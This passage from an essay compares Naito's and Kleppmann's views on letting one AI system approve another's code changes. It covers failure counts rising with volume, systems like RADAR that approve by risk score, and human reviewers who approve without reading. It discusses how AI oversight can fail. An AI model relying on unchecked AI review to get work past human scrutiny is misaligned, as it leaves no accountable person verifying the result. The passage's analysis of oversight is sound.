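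Naito argues against relying on one AI system to approve another's work. The approving system can also be wrong, so somebody has to verify its judgments. If nobody does, a person who approves work based on those judgments is certifying something that no accountable person has reviewed.

A lower error rate may not be enough either. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to a regulator while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Naito thinks the total number of serious failures is what matters when each one does great harm. For ordinary code, three times as many useful changes could be worth 50% more failures, especially if developers can quickly undo the faulty ones.

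Naito's argument doesn't apply to work that a machine can check conclusively, so it is compatible with Kleppmann's. Naito and Kleppmann would probably disagree about very little if every important requirement had a proof. The harder cases are changes like those RADAR approves, where the evidence is a risk score, some tests and another model's assessment.

Requiring a person's approval doesn't ensure that anyone reads the code, because reviewers can approve changes without reading them. A company that wants all approved code to be read also has to limit the changes to what its reviewers have time to read.
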